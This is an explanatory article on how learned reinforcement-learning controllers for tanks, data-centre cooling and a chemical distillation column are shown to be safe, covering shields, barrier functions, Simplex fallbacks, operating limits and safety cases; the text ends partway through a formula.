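# How learned controllers in real use are shown to be safe

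## Learned controllers, safety guarantees and safety cases

A learned controller is a control system whose mapping from measurements to commands comes from machine learning instead of hand-written rules. Such controllers drive robotaxis, cool data centres, run a distillation column at a chemical plant and keep legged robots balanced. Researchers have also tried them on high-altitude balloons and a fusion device, and have proposed them for aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Mistakes in these settings have physical consequences, so someone has to justify switching the controller on. Engineers call that work, and the evidence it produces, assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) defines assurance as justified confidence, based on evidence from development, that a system works as intended.

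Some of that confidence can come from research on safe reinforcement learning, which produces mathematical proofs that a controller will stay within a stated limit if certain assumptions hold. The rest comes from older engineering practices: restricted commands, separate protective devices, tests, and people who watch and can intervene. How much real systems have relied on each is a factual question, and a household example can introduce the terms needed to discuss it.

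### A tank, a valve and a policy

A controller works in a loop. Sensors measure the state of some equipment, the controller picks a command, an actuator such as a valve or motor carries it out, and the sensors measure the result. The loop is closed if the controller uses that result to pick its next command, and open if it doesn't. Small errors can build up in a closed loop because each command changes the measurements that the next one depends on.

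*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open, and the outflow is always between 0 and 1 litre per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must stay in position for at least three seconds after it opens or closes. A heater keeps the water warm, and the controller is learned because nobody knows how the heater's energy use depends on the water level.

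The controller learns a policy, a rule that picks an action from what the system observes. In the tank example, the policy turns a water level into "open" or "closed"; in larger systems it is often a neural network. Reinforcement learning (RL) finds a policy by trial and error. At each step the learning program observes the state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, which for the tank could be minus the energy the heater used in that second. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The underlying model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the rewards.

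An MDP does not forbid overflows. A designer can subtract a penalty from the reward when water spills, but the best policy then trades spills against energy use at a rate set by the penalty. Learning by trial and error also involves trying actions that cause spills.

### What a formal guarantee covers

A formal safe RL guarantee is a proof that, under stated assumptions, a policy meets a safety constraint during training or use. These guarantees vary widely in strength.

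The constrained Markov decision process takes overflow out of the reward and keeps a separate account of it. Each step now carries a cost c as well, say 1 for every second in which water runs over the rim, and the designer sets a budget d:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) allows several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough for the tank. The E on the right matters most, because it makes the budget an average over many runs. If we ignore discounting and set d to 0.1, a policy that spills nothing in 99 runs and floods the floor for ten seconds in the hundredth has an average cost of exactly 0.1, so it satisfies the constraint. Setting d to zero would rule that policy out, but it doesn't ensure that training produces a policy that meets the constraint. Training algorithms search for one using sampled runs, and Yun, Li and Azizan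 (2026) point out in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* that the resulting policies may perform well in experiments without any formal guarantee that they satisfy the constraint. Anyone who relies on this formulation is assuming that the cost captures the harm, that the training runs resemble real use, that the search ended within the budget, and that an average is the right thing to limit.

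A shield restricts individual actions. Alshiekh and colleagues write the tank's safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually hold, and add an abstraction of the tank, a coarse description of every way the water level can change given the known flow ranges. An algorithm then combines the two into a game in which an opponent chooses the flows and the controller chooses the valve position. For this small tank, the game has 602 states. The algorithm finds every state from which the controller can stay safe forever, whatever the opponent does, and the shield permits only actions that keep the game in those states.

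In practice the shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres may enter and none leave, raising the level from 93 to 99 litres, the top of the band that the abstraction treats as safe. When the tank runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank can lose 3 litres before a newly closed valve may open again. The designer can place the shield before the policy, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after it, where it replaces unsafe choices. A shield placed after the policy must stay there when training ends, because the final policy may still choose unsafe actions.

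This guarantee holds only if the abstraction is conservative, meaning that it includes every behaviour of the real tank. Suppose the supply pressure rises and 3 litres a second come in. A valve opened at 93 litres then admits 9 litres, and the tank overflows even though the shield works exactly as proved. The construction counts this case as a win for the controller, because the controller only has to succeed when the tank behaves as the abstraction allows. The shield also needs an accurate level sensor.

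Control barrier functions do a similar job for systems that change continuously, so for this purpose the tank needs a valve that can throttle the flow. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define the safe set as all states x at which some function h(x) is zero or greater. For the tank, let h be 100 minus the level, the room left. The condition is that at every state some available command achieves

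dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The room left may shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out. Take α(h) = 0.1h. The water may then rise by 1 litre a second when the tank holds 90 litres, by 0.2 when it holds 98, and not at all at 100. It follows that h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−0.1t), which never reaches zero, so a tank that starts below the rim stays below it. A filter between policy and valve enforces the condition by choosing, at each instant, the permitted command closest to the one the policy picked. Below 80 litres even the full 2 litres a second is within the limit, and the policy's command passes through unchanged.

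The guarantee assumes a model of the dynamics, an equation for how the state responds to each command. Ames and colleagues acknowledge that noise and modelling errors might push a system out of the safe set, and show that the same condition then drives it back. This helps if a robot has only strayed past a safety margin, but is less useful once harm has occurred, such as a water spill.

Finding h is easy for a tank but hard for most other systems. It has to exclude states where no safety limit has been broken yet but breaking one is unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. Yun and colleagues note that building and verifying these sets of safe states scales poorly with the number of state variables. Their method avoids computing the set in advance. It simulates a learned backup policy forward from the current state and allows only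 commands that leave a safe route to a small region where a simple controller is certified. The method had no safety violations in tests on tasks with up to ten state variables, including a simulated quadrotor. However, their theorems assume that the dynamics are known and deterministic.

### Assurance without a proof

An engineer who has no proof that a learned controller is safe can still limit its commands, add an independent interlock and keep a fallback ready. For a tank, the learned controller might choose only a setpoint, or target level, between 20 and 80 litres, while an ordinary controller holds the tank at that level. An interlock is an automatic protection that acts when a measured limit is crossed. Here it could be a float switch near the rim that closes a second inlet valve through its own wiring. It is independent because it shares neither software nor a sensor with the learned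 controller. The fallback could be a simple rule that opens the main inlet valve at 30 litres and closes it at 70.

Other measures inform the people who decide whether to use a controller. Simulation can cover years of water use in an afternoon, including patterns no household would produce, but the results apply only to a tank that behaves like the simulated one. In a staged release, the new controller first runs in shadow mode, where its commands have no effect, then with a technician beside the valve, then in one building, then in many. The operating record grows along the way. Hours without an overflow can justify continuing or extending the controller's use, but not the decision to start using it, because no record exists at that point.

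### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance, as Hobbs and colleagues describe it, is an architecture in which a monitor watches the system and the output of an unverified primary controller, and a backup controller replaces or modifies the command when safety requires it. The primary controller can be a person, as it was in May 2016, when a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up. The requirements for that system ranked doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions, an order that Hobbs and colleagues consider critical to its acceptance.

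The classic form of the idea is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as switching between a high-assurance subsystem and a high-performance one, so that the whole system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second. Sha explains the principle with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A system has two sorting programs, a fast one that can't be verified and a slow one that has been. It runs the fast program and checks that the output is sorted, which is quick to do. If the output is wrong or late, it uses the slow program instead, so the answer is always right and usually fast.

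No such check is possible in physical control, because often nobody can tell whether a valve command is correct. Sha's solution is to accept any command, correct or not, that is sure to keep the system within the stability margin of the simple controller, and to reject all others. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated flight control software and a secondary controller based on control laws from the older 747. The new software should fly the aircraft only within the envelope that the old laws can stabilise.

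The difficult part is deciding when to switch to the simple controller. Foo, in slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, compares switching at the edge of the permitted states to stopping a car just before it hits the wall. The switch has to happen at the edge of a smaller recovery region, from which the simple controller can still bring the system back. For the on/off tank, 99 litres is too late, since a valve that has just opened can add another 6. Switching at 93 leaves enough room. The shield calculation also gives 93, because both calculations find the last moment at which a safe way out exists. Foo adds that for chemical processes without a precise model of the plant, engineers may have to find the recovery region by experiment.

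Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, distinguish switching, which hands control to the safe controller, from shielding, which rejects or alters individual actions but leaves the learned controller in charge. Designers can combine the two, and must also decide when the learned controller gets control back after a switch. If it returns as soon as the level drops below the threshold, the two controllers may alternate rapidly and wear out the valve. A latched design instead waits for a separate release condition.

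This approach appeals for learned controllers because the proof is much smaller. It covers a threshold and a valve-closing rule, and nobody has to repeat it each time the neural network changes. According to Sha, the proof holds only if faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, the simple part runs on time, and the simple part works despite every fault in the assumed fault model. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance should increase confidence but does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

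A Simplex system can have either a formal guarantee or just an engineering override. The system has a formal guarantee, even though its learned policy has none, if someone has proved that the fallback recovers from every state at which the switch can occur. If an experienced operator chose the switching threshold without such a proof, the switch is an engineering override, though it may work very well.

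### The safety case and what carries it

A safety case brings these materials together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The top-level claim here is that the learned controller will not flood the plant room. The argument breaks this claim into parts (the policy rarely lets the water approach the rim, and if it does, something else closes the inlet) and gives the reasons they are sufficient. Evidence such as simulation logs or the float switch's test certificate supports each part. The claim has to specify its setting, here a mains supply that delivers no more than 2 litres a second. For automated vehicles, this setting is called the operational design domain (ODD) and covers the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is designed to operate.

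A formal proof is one piece of evidence among others in a safety case. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) builds a safety case for a robot that inspects a nuclear store. It attaches results from verification software to individual claims in a diagram. The framework would reopen a claim if monitoring in service detected a broken assumption. For the shield, a pressure gauge on the tank's supply pipe could provide that monitoring.

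The UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as built around a safety case and a safety management system. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft set no single fixed performance figure. Assessment therefore depends heavily on judging which parts of a safety argument support its conclusion.

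To judge whether a safety argument depended on an item of evidence, it helps to ask whether the people responsible could have justified switching the controller on without it. If they could, the item was useful but not necessary.

Suppose the tank has a shield with its proof, a float switch, a set of simulations and a technician present for the first week. The safety argument depends mainly on the float switch. Without the proof, the float switch would still close the inlet. The tank might trip more often, but the owner could reasonably go ahead. Without the simulations, the first week would be more tedious for the technician, but little else would change. Without the float switch, safety would depend on a level sensor and an assumption about supply pressure, with a technician there only for the first week. That is not enough for a tank that stands above an electrical switchboard.

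Whether the proof is enough by itself depends on the system. It might be if a flow restrictor physically limited the flow to 2 litres a second and the tank had two reliable level sensors. Removing items from the safety case one at a time can also mislead when two of them back each other up. If the tank had an overflow pipe leading to a drain, neither the pipe nor the float switch would look essential until both were removed, so such items have to be removed together. The acceptable failure rate also depends on the consequences of failure. Hobbs and colleagues cite a threshold of one failure in a billion flight hours for commercial aircraft, but the owner of a tank above a floor drain can accept a much higher rate.

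### From demonstration to public service

What people must justify also depends on the controller's stage of deployment. In a research demonstration, specialists run it briefly on equipment they control to find out whether it works. In a supervised field trial, it runs in its real environment, with people assigned to watch it and stop it if necessary. In routine service, it does a job day after day under an operator's normal arrangements, with staff or a driver able to step in. In unsupervised public service, nobody on the spot is responsible for intervening, and the people at risk include passers-by who never agreed to take part.

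| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Research demonstration | Plasma control in the TCV fusion device; neural networks proposed for aircraft collision avoidance |
| Supervised field trial | Loon's high-altitude balloons |
| Routine service | Data-centre cooling; a distillation column; legged robots; end-to-end driving policies with a responsible driver |
| Unsupervised public service | Robotaxis; end-to-end driving policies with no driver |

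End-to-end driving policies, in which one network turns camera images into driving decisions, appear twice because the same kind of network can be used with or without a responsible driver. The safety case can cite a driver who is expected to brake, but it needs other evidence when there is no such driver.

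## Limiting what the controller may command in data-centre cooling

The learned controllers that cool data centres mostly choose setpoints, such as a water temperature, as in the tank example. Servers turn the electricity they use into heat. Chillers and cooling towers cool water, pumps carry it to air handlers, and fans blow the cooled air along the server racks. Too little cooling slows or damages the servers, and too much wastes electricity.

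Google (2016) announced that machine learning from its DeepMind laboratory had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by up to 40%. At that stage the system only made recommendations, which operators vetted and carried out themselves. Unlike shadow mode, this let operators see the results of following the advice. Chemical plants have also had operators review a controller's recommendations before letting it act on its own. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that operators learned new practices from the system, such as spreading the load over more equipment, but found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The operators asked for similar savings without the manual work, and by August 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres.

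Sending commands straight to the equipment removed a safeguard, because an operator would refuse an instruction to switch off every chiller. Pumps and valves carry out whatever command they receive, so something else has to block the bad ones.

### One control cycle

Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors in the cooling plant and sends the data to a program in the cloud, where neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperatures. From billions of possible actions, the program removes actions with low-confidence predictions and those that break safety constraints written by the operators. It then picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use. The data centre's local control system checks that command against its own constraints before carrying it out.

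Suppose the operators allow chilled water between 6 and 12 °C. The cloud program should never send a setpoint of 14 °C, but if a software update deletes that rule or the message gets corrupted on the way, the local system still rejects the command. This second check can't help if the cloud program and the local system omit the same constraint.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms and explain only some of them, but the failures they would catch follow from how they work.

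| Mechanism | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Poor predictions in conditions the networks have seldom met |
| Two-layer verification | Commands outside the limits, including those caused by a fault in the cloud program |
| Continuous monitoring | Commands that pass both checks but still lead to a broken limit |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state | A broken limit that nobody has noticed or had time to deal with |
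| Smooth transfer during failover | Sudden changes to pumps and fans that would cause a second disturbance |
| Constant communication between cloud and plant | A lost connection that leaves the equipment following an old command |
| Rules and heuristics as backup | A plant with no working controller after the learned one drops out |
| Human override | Problems that people see and the software doesn't, such as a leak |

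The on-site rules serve as the simple controller in a Simplex architecture. Gamble and Gao offer no proof that these rules can always recover the plant, so the failover is an engineering override. Most of the mechanisms also act after a bad command has taken effect, which is acceptable only if harm develops slowly.

### How slow warming buys time

Suppose a bad command leaves a server hall short of cooling, so that it warms by 0.3 °C a minute, starting from 5 °C below its limit. The hall would reach the limit after 5 ÷ 0.3, or about 17 minutes, which leaves three full control cycles to detect the fault and fail over.

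In the worst case, the hall starts to warm just after a sensor snapshot. The next snapshot, at minute 5, shows a rise of 1.5 °C, which could be a passing change in server load. At minute 10 the rise is 3 °C, and the monitor hands control to the on-site rules. If the rules restore the missing cooling in three equal steps, one immediately and the others at five-minute intervals, the hall warms by another 1 °C and then 0.5 °C, peaking 4.5 °C above its starting temperature, just inside the limit. If the monitor waited for a third snapshot before handing over, the same three steps would let the hall exceed the limit.

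Those 17 minutes depend partly on the bounds on commands. Suppose that permitted commands can warm the hall by at most 0.3 °C a minute, while shutting off the cooling would warm it by 1 °C a minute. Without bounds, one bad command could shut off the cooling and use up the whole margin in a single cycle.

A rate limit, which caps how far a command may move in one step, adds more time. If the controller may cut cooling by at most a third of its permitted range in each cycle, the hall warms by 0.1 °C a minute in the first cycle, 0.2 in the second and 0.3 from then on. The hall then takes almost 22 minutes to reach its temperature limit, which allows one more cycle than without the rate limit.

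The method suits systems that change slowly. By the same arithmetic, equipment that warmed by 0.3 °C a second would reach its limit in 17 seconds, probably before the next snapshot.

### The price of a narrow operating range

The system improved cooling efficiency by 12% when it first took direct control and by about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao measured this in kilowatts of power per ton of cooling, relative to performance before AI control. They attribute the increase to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to over 80 million.

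Google limited the system to a narrower operating range for safety and reliability, and accepted smaller savings in return. Gamble and Gao don't say how much smaller. Comparing the 40% saving from 2016 with the 30% saving from 2018 doesn't show this, because the first figure was a maximum and the second an average. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings from AI cooling are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what other operators can achieve.

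Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Any such change would affect both the safety argument and the electricity bill. If the hall in the example ran 2 °C warmer, its margin would shrink from 5 °C to 3 °C and the time available from 17 minutes to 10. The monitor would then have to act on the first snapshot and raise more false alarms.

### Range and rate limits on a server floor

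Another Google team published a more detailed design in the same year. Lazic, Lu and colleagues, in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, let a learned controller set the fan speeds and water valves of dozens of air handlers on one server floor. For each fan and valve, the command u had to satisfy two conditions at every 30-second step t:

u_min ≤ u[t] ≤ u_max and |u[t] − u[t−1]| ≤ Δ

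The first limit keeps the command within a range that the team took from historical data. The second restricts how much the command may change in one step, because large, abrupt changes may wear out the hardware. Where no historical data exist, Lazic and colleagues suggest starting with a conservative range and expanding it gradually.

These limits allowed the program to learn while the data centre was running. For three hours, it moved every fan and valve at random within the limits and recorded the results, which it used to fit a linear model that predicts temperatures and air pressures from the previous five steps. The controller then used this model for model-predictive control. Every 30 seconds, it took new measurements, worked out the best sequence of commands for a short period ahead, and carried out only the first command. Recalculating this often limits the effect of errors in the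 model.

Only the fans and valves had hard limits. The controller had a target temperature and a penalty that grew with the square of the deviation from it, but no constraint to keep the temperature from exceeding the safe maximum. The experiment's safety therefore depended on a human judgement that no command within the chosen ranges would overheat the floor before someone could respond.

Lazic and colleagues compared one day of learned control with a week under the existing local controllers. Under similar conditions, the learned controller used less power and water overall, although the local controllers did better when the incoming water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded. The researchers estimate that learned control could save about 9% of server-floor cooling costs, but say a precise figure would need longer experiments.

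A model trained on a week of historical data controlled the floor less efficiently than one trained on three hours of exploration, despite having 56 times as much data. The old controllers had kept conditions so steady that the historical data contained little information about what the fans and valves could do.

### Guaranteed commands and predicted temperatures

The most complete public account of this kind of controller is *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022). It describes experiments by DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane in two commercial buildings, one at a university campus and one at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The controller's core algorithm, which the paper calls reinforcement learning (RL), resembles the one in Google's data centres. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement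 Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed RL without a public primary source that rules out predictive control. The distinction matters little for safety, because limits, checks and fallbacks work the same way whichever method picks the commands.

The controller had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. An action constraint might cap a chiller's temperature setpoint at 42 °F. The controller can guarantee that it meets such a constraint because it checks each of up to 100,000 candidate actions and discards those that break a rule. An observation constraint might require the water temperature to stay below 45 °F for the next 15 minutes. The controller can only predict whether an action will satisfy this kind of constraint, since the outcome also depends on the weather and on how many people are in the building.

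For those predictions, Luo and colleagues trained an ensemble of ten neural networks with the same design but different random starting weights. The program keeps an action only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation, u is the limit and α was set to 1. Take the 45 °F limit and an average prediction of 44.2 °F. If the networks differ by a standard deviation of 0.5 °F, the sum is 44.7 and the action stays in. If they differ by 1 °F, it is 45.2 and the action goes out. From the remaining actions the program usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. About 5% of the time it tries a promising action it is less sure of, but only from the same filtered set.

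Luo and colleagues considered the usual formulations from safe RL research. They found it very hard to obtain penalty values that reflected how much a violation mattered, and impossible to guarantee that future measurements would satisfy hard constraints. Their design meets those constraints only if its prediction model is right.

The building's existing rule-based program, known as the sequence of operations, ran the plant by default, and the learned controller took over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rule-based program automatically if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. Staff could also switch the learned controller off whenever its recommendations made them uneasy. An operator then had to flip the switch again to restore learned control, which makes this a latched design. The building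 management system also had its own safety checks and could alter a command before passing it on.

Each experiment lasted three months, and the learned controller and the rule-based controller ran on alternate days. The savings were about 9% and 13%. The learned controller met its observation constraints most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. Some violations occurred because people had set limits too tight for either controller to meet.

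### Later systems

Several newer systems limit the controller in other ways. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a policy that has controlled only the supply airflow setpoint in a pilot region since 2021. The permitted ranges for temperature and humidity stay fixed. Meta trained the policy in a physics-based simulator because trial and error on a live site could overheat servers. On average the policy cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4%, and Meta was extending it to other existing data centres in 2024.

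The operator of a commercial data centre in China limited how much equipment a learned controller could command. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the controller in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained it on historical records, without a simulator. The operator first let it control four of the eleven cooling units in a room, then six, then all of them. While it controlled only four, bad commands would still have left the other seven working normally.

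Only a penalty in the reward, not a rule, discouraged the policy itself from letting the air get too warm. For each sensor, the reward fell in proportion to ln(1 + exp(T − ρ)), where T is the measured temperature and ρ the threshold. This term is about 0.13 when the air is two degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 2.13 two degrees above it, so the policy has a reason to stay well below the threshold. Over more than 2,000 hours, Zhan and colleagues saw no temperature violations, and cooling efficiency improved by 14% to 21%. On a small test rig with 22 servers, two other learned controllers used less energy but let the air get too warm.

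*5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency* (Benitez, 2026) describes a gateway at the data-centre company Equinix that sits between a learned airflow controller and the local equipment. The gateway blocks any recommendation that would take the site outside safe operating limits, and reports the rejection so that the controller learns to avoid similar recommendations. Equinix credits the controller with saving 900 MWh a year at a Frankfurt site.

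Jim Gao, who co-wrote Google's 2018 account, later co-founded Phaidra, which sells learned controllers for industrial plants. Phaidra's *Virtual plant operator technology* (2024) describes limits that start tighter than the equipment requires and loosen as operators gain confidence. The plant returns to local control if a sensor drifts, the connection is lost or a constraint is wrongly configured. Some operators still prefer advice to automatic control. *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (Salivio, 2026) reports that a Phaidra product at Aligned Data Centers has read-only access, so it can diagnose faults and guide staff but cannot command the plant.

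### Unsafe combinations and confident mistakes

Limiting each setpoint separately can still allow dangerous combinations. Suppose a hall needs 900 units of cooling, and the cooling it gets equals the airflow percentage multiplied by the temperature difference between the return air, at 35 °C, and the supply air. The limits allow airflow from 60% to 100% and supply air from 18 to 25 °C. Full airflow at 25 °C gives 100 × 10 = 1,000 units, and 60% airflow at 18 °C gives 60 × 17 = 1,020, so both are enough. But 60% airflow at 25 °C gives only 60 × 10 = 600, although each setpoint is within its limits.

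Raising the minimum airflow to 90% solves the problem, since even 25 °C air then supplies 900 units. But it also forbids the safe combination of slow fans and cold air. This greatly increases fan power, which rises with the cube of fan speed, so a fan at 60% speed uses only about 22% of full power. Meta's policy issues only one command, so it cannot combine its own commands unsafely, but low airflow can still coincide with warm supply air.

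The alternative is a joint constraint, which here requires the product to be at least 900. The cooling system uses less energy under such rules, but they are harder to write. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily recognise a bad situation but struggled to list every constraint in advance. One rule combined six measurements and manager-set values in nested minimums and maximums. Some rules contradicted each other and left no permitted action, so engineers had to trace the conflict and work with Trane to fix it. Limits can also span hours. A chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the team used hand-written rules to choose how many chillers to run.

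Confidence estimates have a different weakness. An ensemble's standard deviation measures how much its networks disagree, but networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. Luo and colleagues found that early models often ignored the proposed actions and based their predictions only on the plant's current state. The models still looked accurate on historical data because the old rules had rarely varied those actions. Ten such networks could make similar predictions for a command even if none of them had learned its effects.

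The engineers found this fault, which the uncertainty estimate had not exposed, by changing one action at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected, for instance that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy. They turned dozens of these expectations into automated tests, and the combined score became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

Faulty sensors can make both the predictions and the checks wrong. At one site, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the main water sensor, which the constraint used. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F so that the main sensor would show the permitted 45 °F. This is sensible if the main sensor is right, but if it reads low, the water is too warm and every check that relies on that sensor will still pass.

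### What carried the argument

The safety argument for these systems rested mainly on the local controls, which enforced limits that the learned controller could not change and had conventional rules ready to take over. Google could have justified direct control without uncertainty estimates, though with more failovers and perhaps a narrower range. Without local limits and a fallback, safety would have depended on the neural networks being right or an operator noticing their errors in time. The strongest guarantee in any of the published designs was that commands would satisfy the action constraints, because any that violated them were discarded. People who knew the plant still had to judge whether commands within those constraints would keep it cool.

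Safety also depended on having time to respond, and newer equipment allows less of it. Phaidra (2026) describes liquid-cooled AI computers whose power demand can jump from idle to maximum within seconds. Conventional controllers respond only after the coolant warms, three to five minutes late, so operators overcool the water to leave a buffer. Phaidra's learned controller, which the company trained in simulation before using it on live systems, monitors the power supply to the racks instead and responds in under 10 seconds. *Liquid Cooling Agent* reports temperature spikes of about 1 °C instead of 5 to 6 °C.

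A spike of 5 to 6 °C would use up the example hall's whole margin. Failing over to the conventional controller would also bring back the delay that causes such spikes. Overcooled water can absorb them, but the learned controller is attractive partly because it lets operators run the water warmer. A fallback that was adequate with cold water then needs testing again at the higher temperature. If it fails, the remaining protection is that the processors slow down when they get too hot.

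## Keeping operators and independent protection in place in chemical plants

Chemical plants had alarms, interlocks and relief valves long before anyone proposed using learned controllers, because many of the substances they handle can burn, explode or poison people. A learned controller can cause a disturbance, but several other safeguards must also fail before anyone gets hurt. The fullest public example is a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan, where a reinforcement learning policy has controlled the valves since 2022.

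The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. It belongs to ENEOS Materials, which was part of the chemical company JSR until April 2022. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article sponsored by the control-system maker Yokogawa, describes how operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level in the column steady, since fluctuations can spoil the product, while using as much waste heat as possible to save steam. Sudden rain or snow could upset the balance.

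The plant had tried to automate the job. PID control, the standard feedback method, corrects a valve according to the error between a measurement and its target. Advanced process control adds a model that predicts how the process will respond. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, neither method could control these two valves. ENEOS chose the column because it did not want to replace controllers that already worked well.

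### From simulator to direct control

The project began in August 2020 with a government subsidy. The engineers built a simulator of the column from design information and plant data, and trained the policy in it. Yokogawa (2022) lists the checks that followed. On past operating data, the team checked whether the policy's commands were stable and how it responded when problems occurred. On live data, they also checked product quality and asked veteran operators if they were satisfied with the policy's instructions. If the engineers could not explain the policy's behaviour, or its energy benefit was unclear, they retrained it.

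For the next six months the policy only gave advice. Operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the valve settings they accepted into the plant's main control system. At the earlier rate of one adjustment every 15 minutes, that is about 17,500 rounds of advice on the real column, which a simulator can only approximate. Because operators never entered the settings they refused, the six months produced no evidence of how the column would respond to those settings, and under direct control nobody checks each setting before it is applied.

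The policy then took over the valves, within rule-based limits. Google set similar limits for its cooling controller, but that controller output setpoints rather than valve positions. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The plant's alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment stayed active, the team planned its response to a malfunction of the learned controller, and operators could switch it off at any time.

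### Four years of results

The first long run lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. No operator took over, and all the product met its specification. After a maintenance shutdown, the test continued for about a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS formally adopted the controller in March 2023 and by 2026 had used it for more than four years, with no problems caused by the model.

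Yokogawa (2023) reports that the steam used to maintain the liquid level fell by 40% compared with manual control. This figure does not cover the whole plant. All these results come from the company that runs the column and the company that sells the controller.

The accounts also differ on whether the model changed after a shutdown. The 2023 announcement says the same model was robust enough to stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. Yokogawa's later account describes a new, more stable version that went into use in April 2022, after the scheduled shutdown. Both can be true if they refer to different shutdowns. But if the model did change in April, the 35-day run is evidence about the earlier version, and the new one needed its own checks.

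### What the algorithm limits

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP). Its foundation is a method that Azar, Gómez and Kappen (2010), in *Dynamic Policy Programming*, derived by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a new policy departs from the old one:

rₜ − (1/η) Σₐ π(a|x) log[π(a|x) / π̄(a|x)]

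Here π(a|x) is the probability that the new policy picks action a in state x, π̄ is the old policy, and η is a positive number, with larger values making the penalty weaker. The sum is the relative entropy, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The best new policy under this penalty is the old one with each probability multiplied by exp(η × the action's estimated return), then rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1.

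Suppose the old policy is equally likely to open a valve or leave it alone, and the latest estimate of the return is 2 points higher for opening it. Without the penalty, the new policy would always open the valve. With the penalty, it would open the valve 73% of the time at η = 0.5 and 52.5% of the time at η = 0.05. Early estimates are based on few trials, so changing the policy gradually keeps a single bad estimate from undoing what it has already learned.

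The "kernel" part estimates the value of an action from its similarity to situations already sampled, which helps when there are many sensors. The "factorial" part splits up the set of possible actions. Ten valves with five possible moves each have 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, combinations, but the program has only 50 moves to assess if it can treat the valves one at a time. Zhu, Cui and colleagues used a related algorithm to learn a stable policy for a simulated chemical plant, with results comparable to those of an advanced model-based controller (*Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, 2020).

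Neither feature guarantees safety. The penalty limits how much the policy changes between training rounds, not how far a valve moves, and many small changes can still add up to a dangerous policy. Splitting up the actions saves computation, but it may hide actions that are harmful only in combination, such as the slow fans and warm supply air in the data-centre example.

Azar and colleagues did prove something about their method, but the theorem concerns reward. For a problem with finitely many states and exact calculations, the gap between the policy's return and the best possible return after k rounds is at most

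2γ(4V + log(L)/η) / ((1 − γ)²(k + 1))

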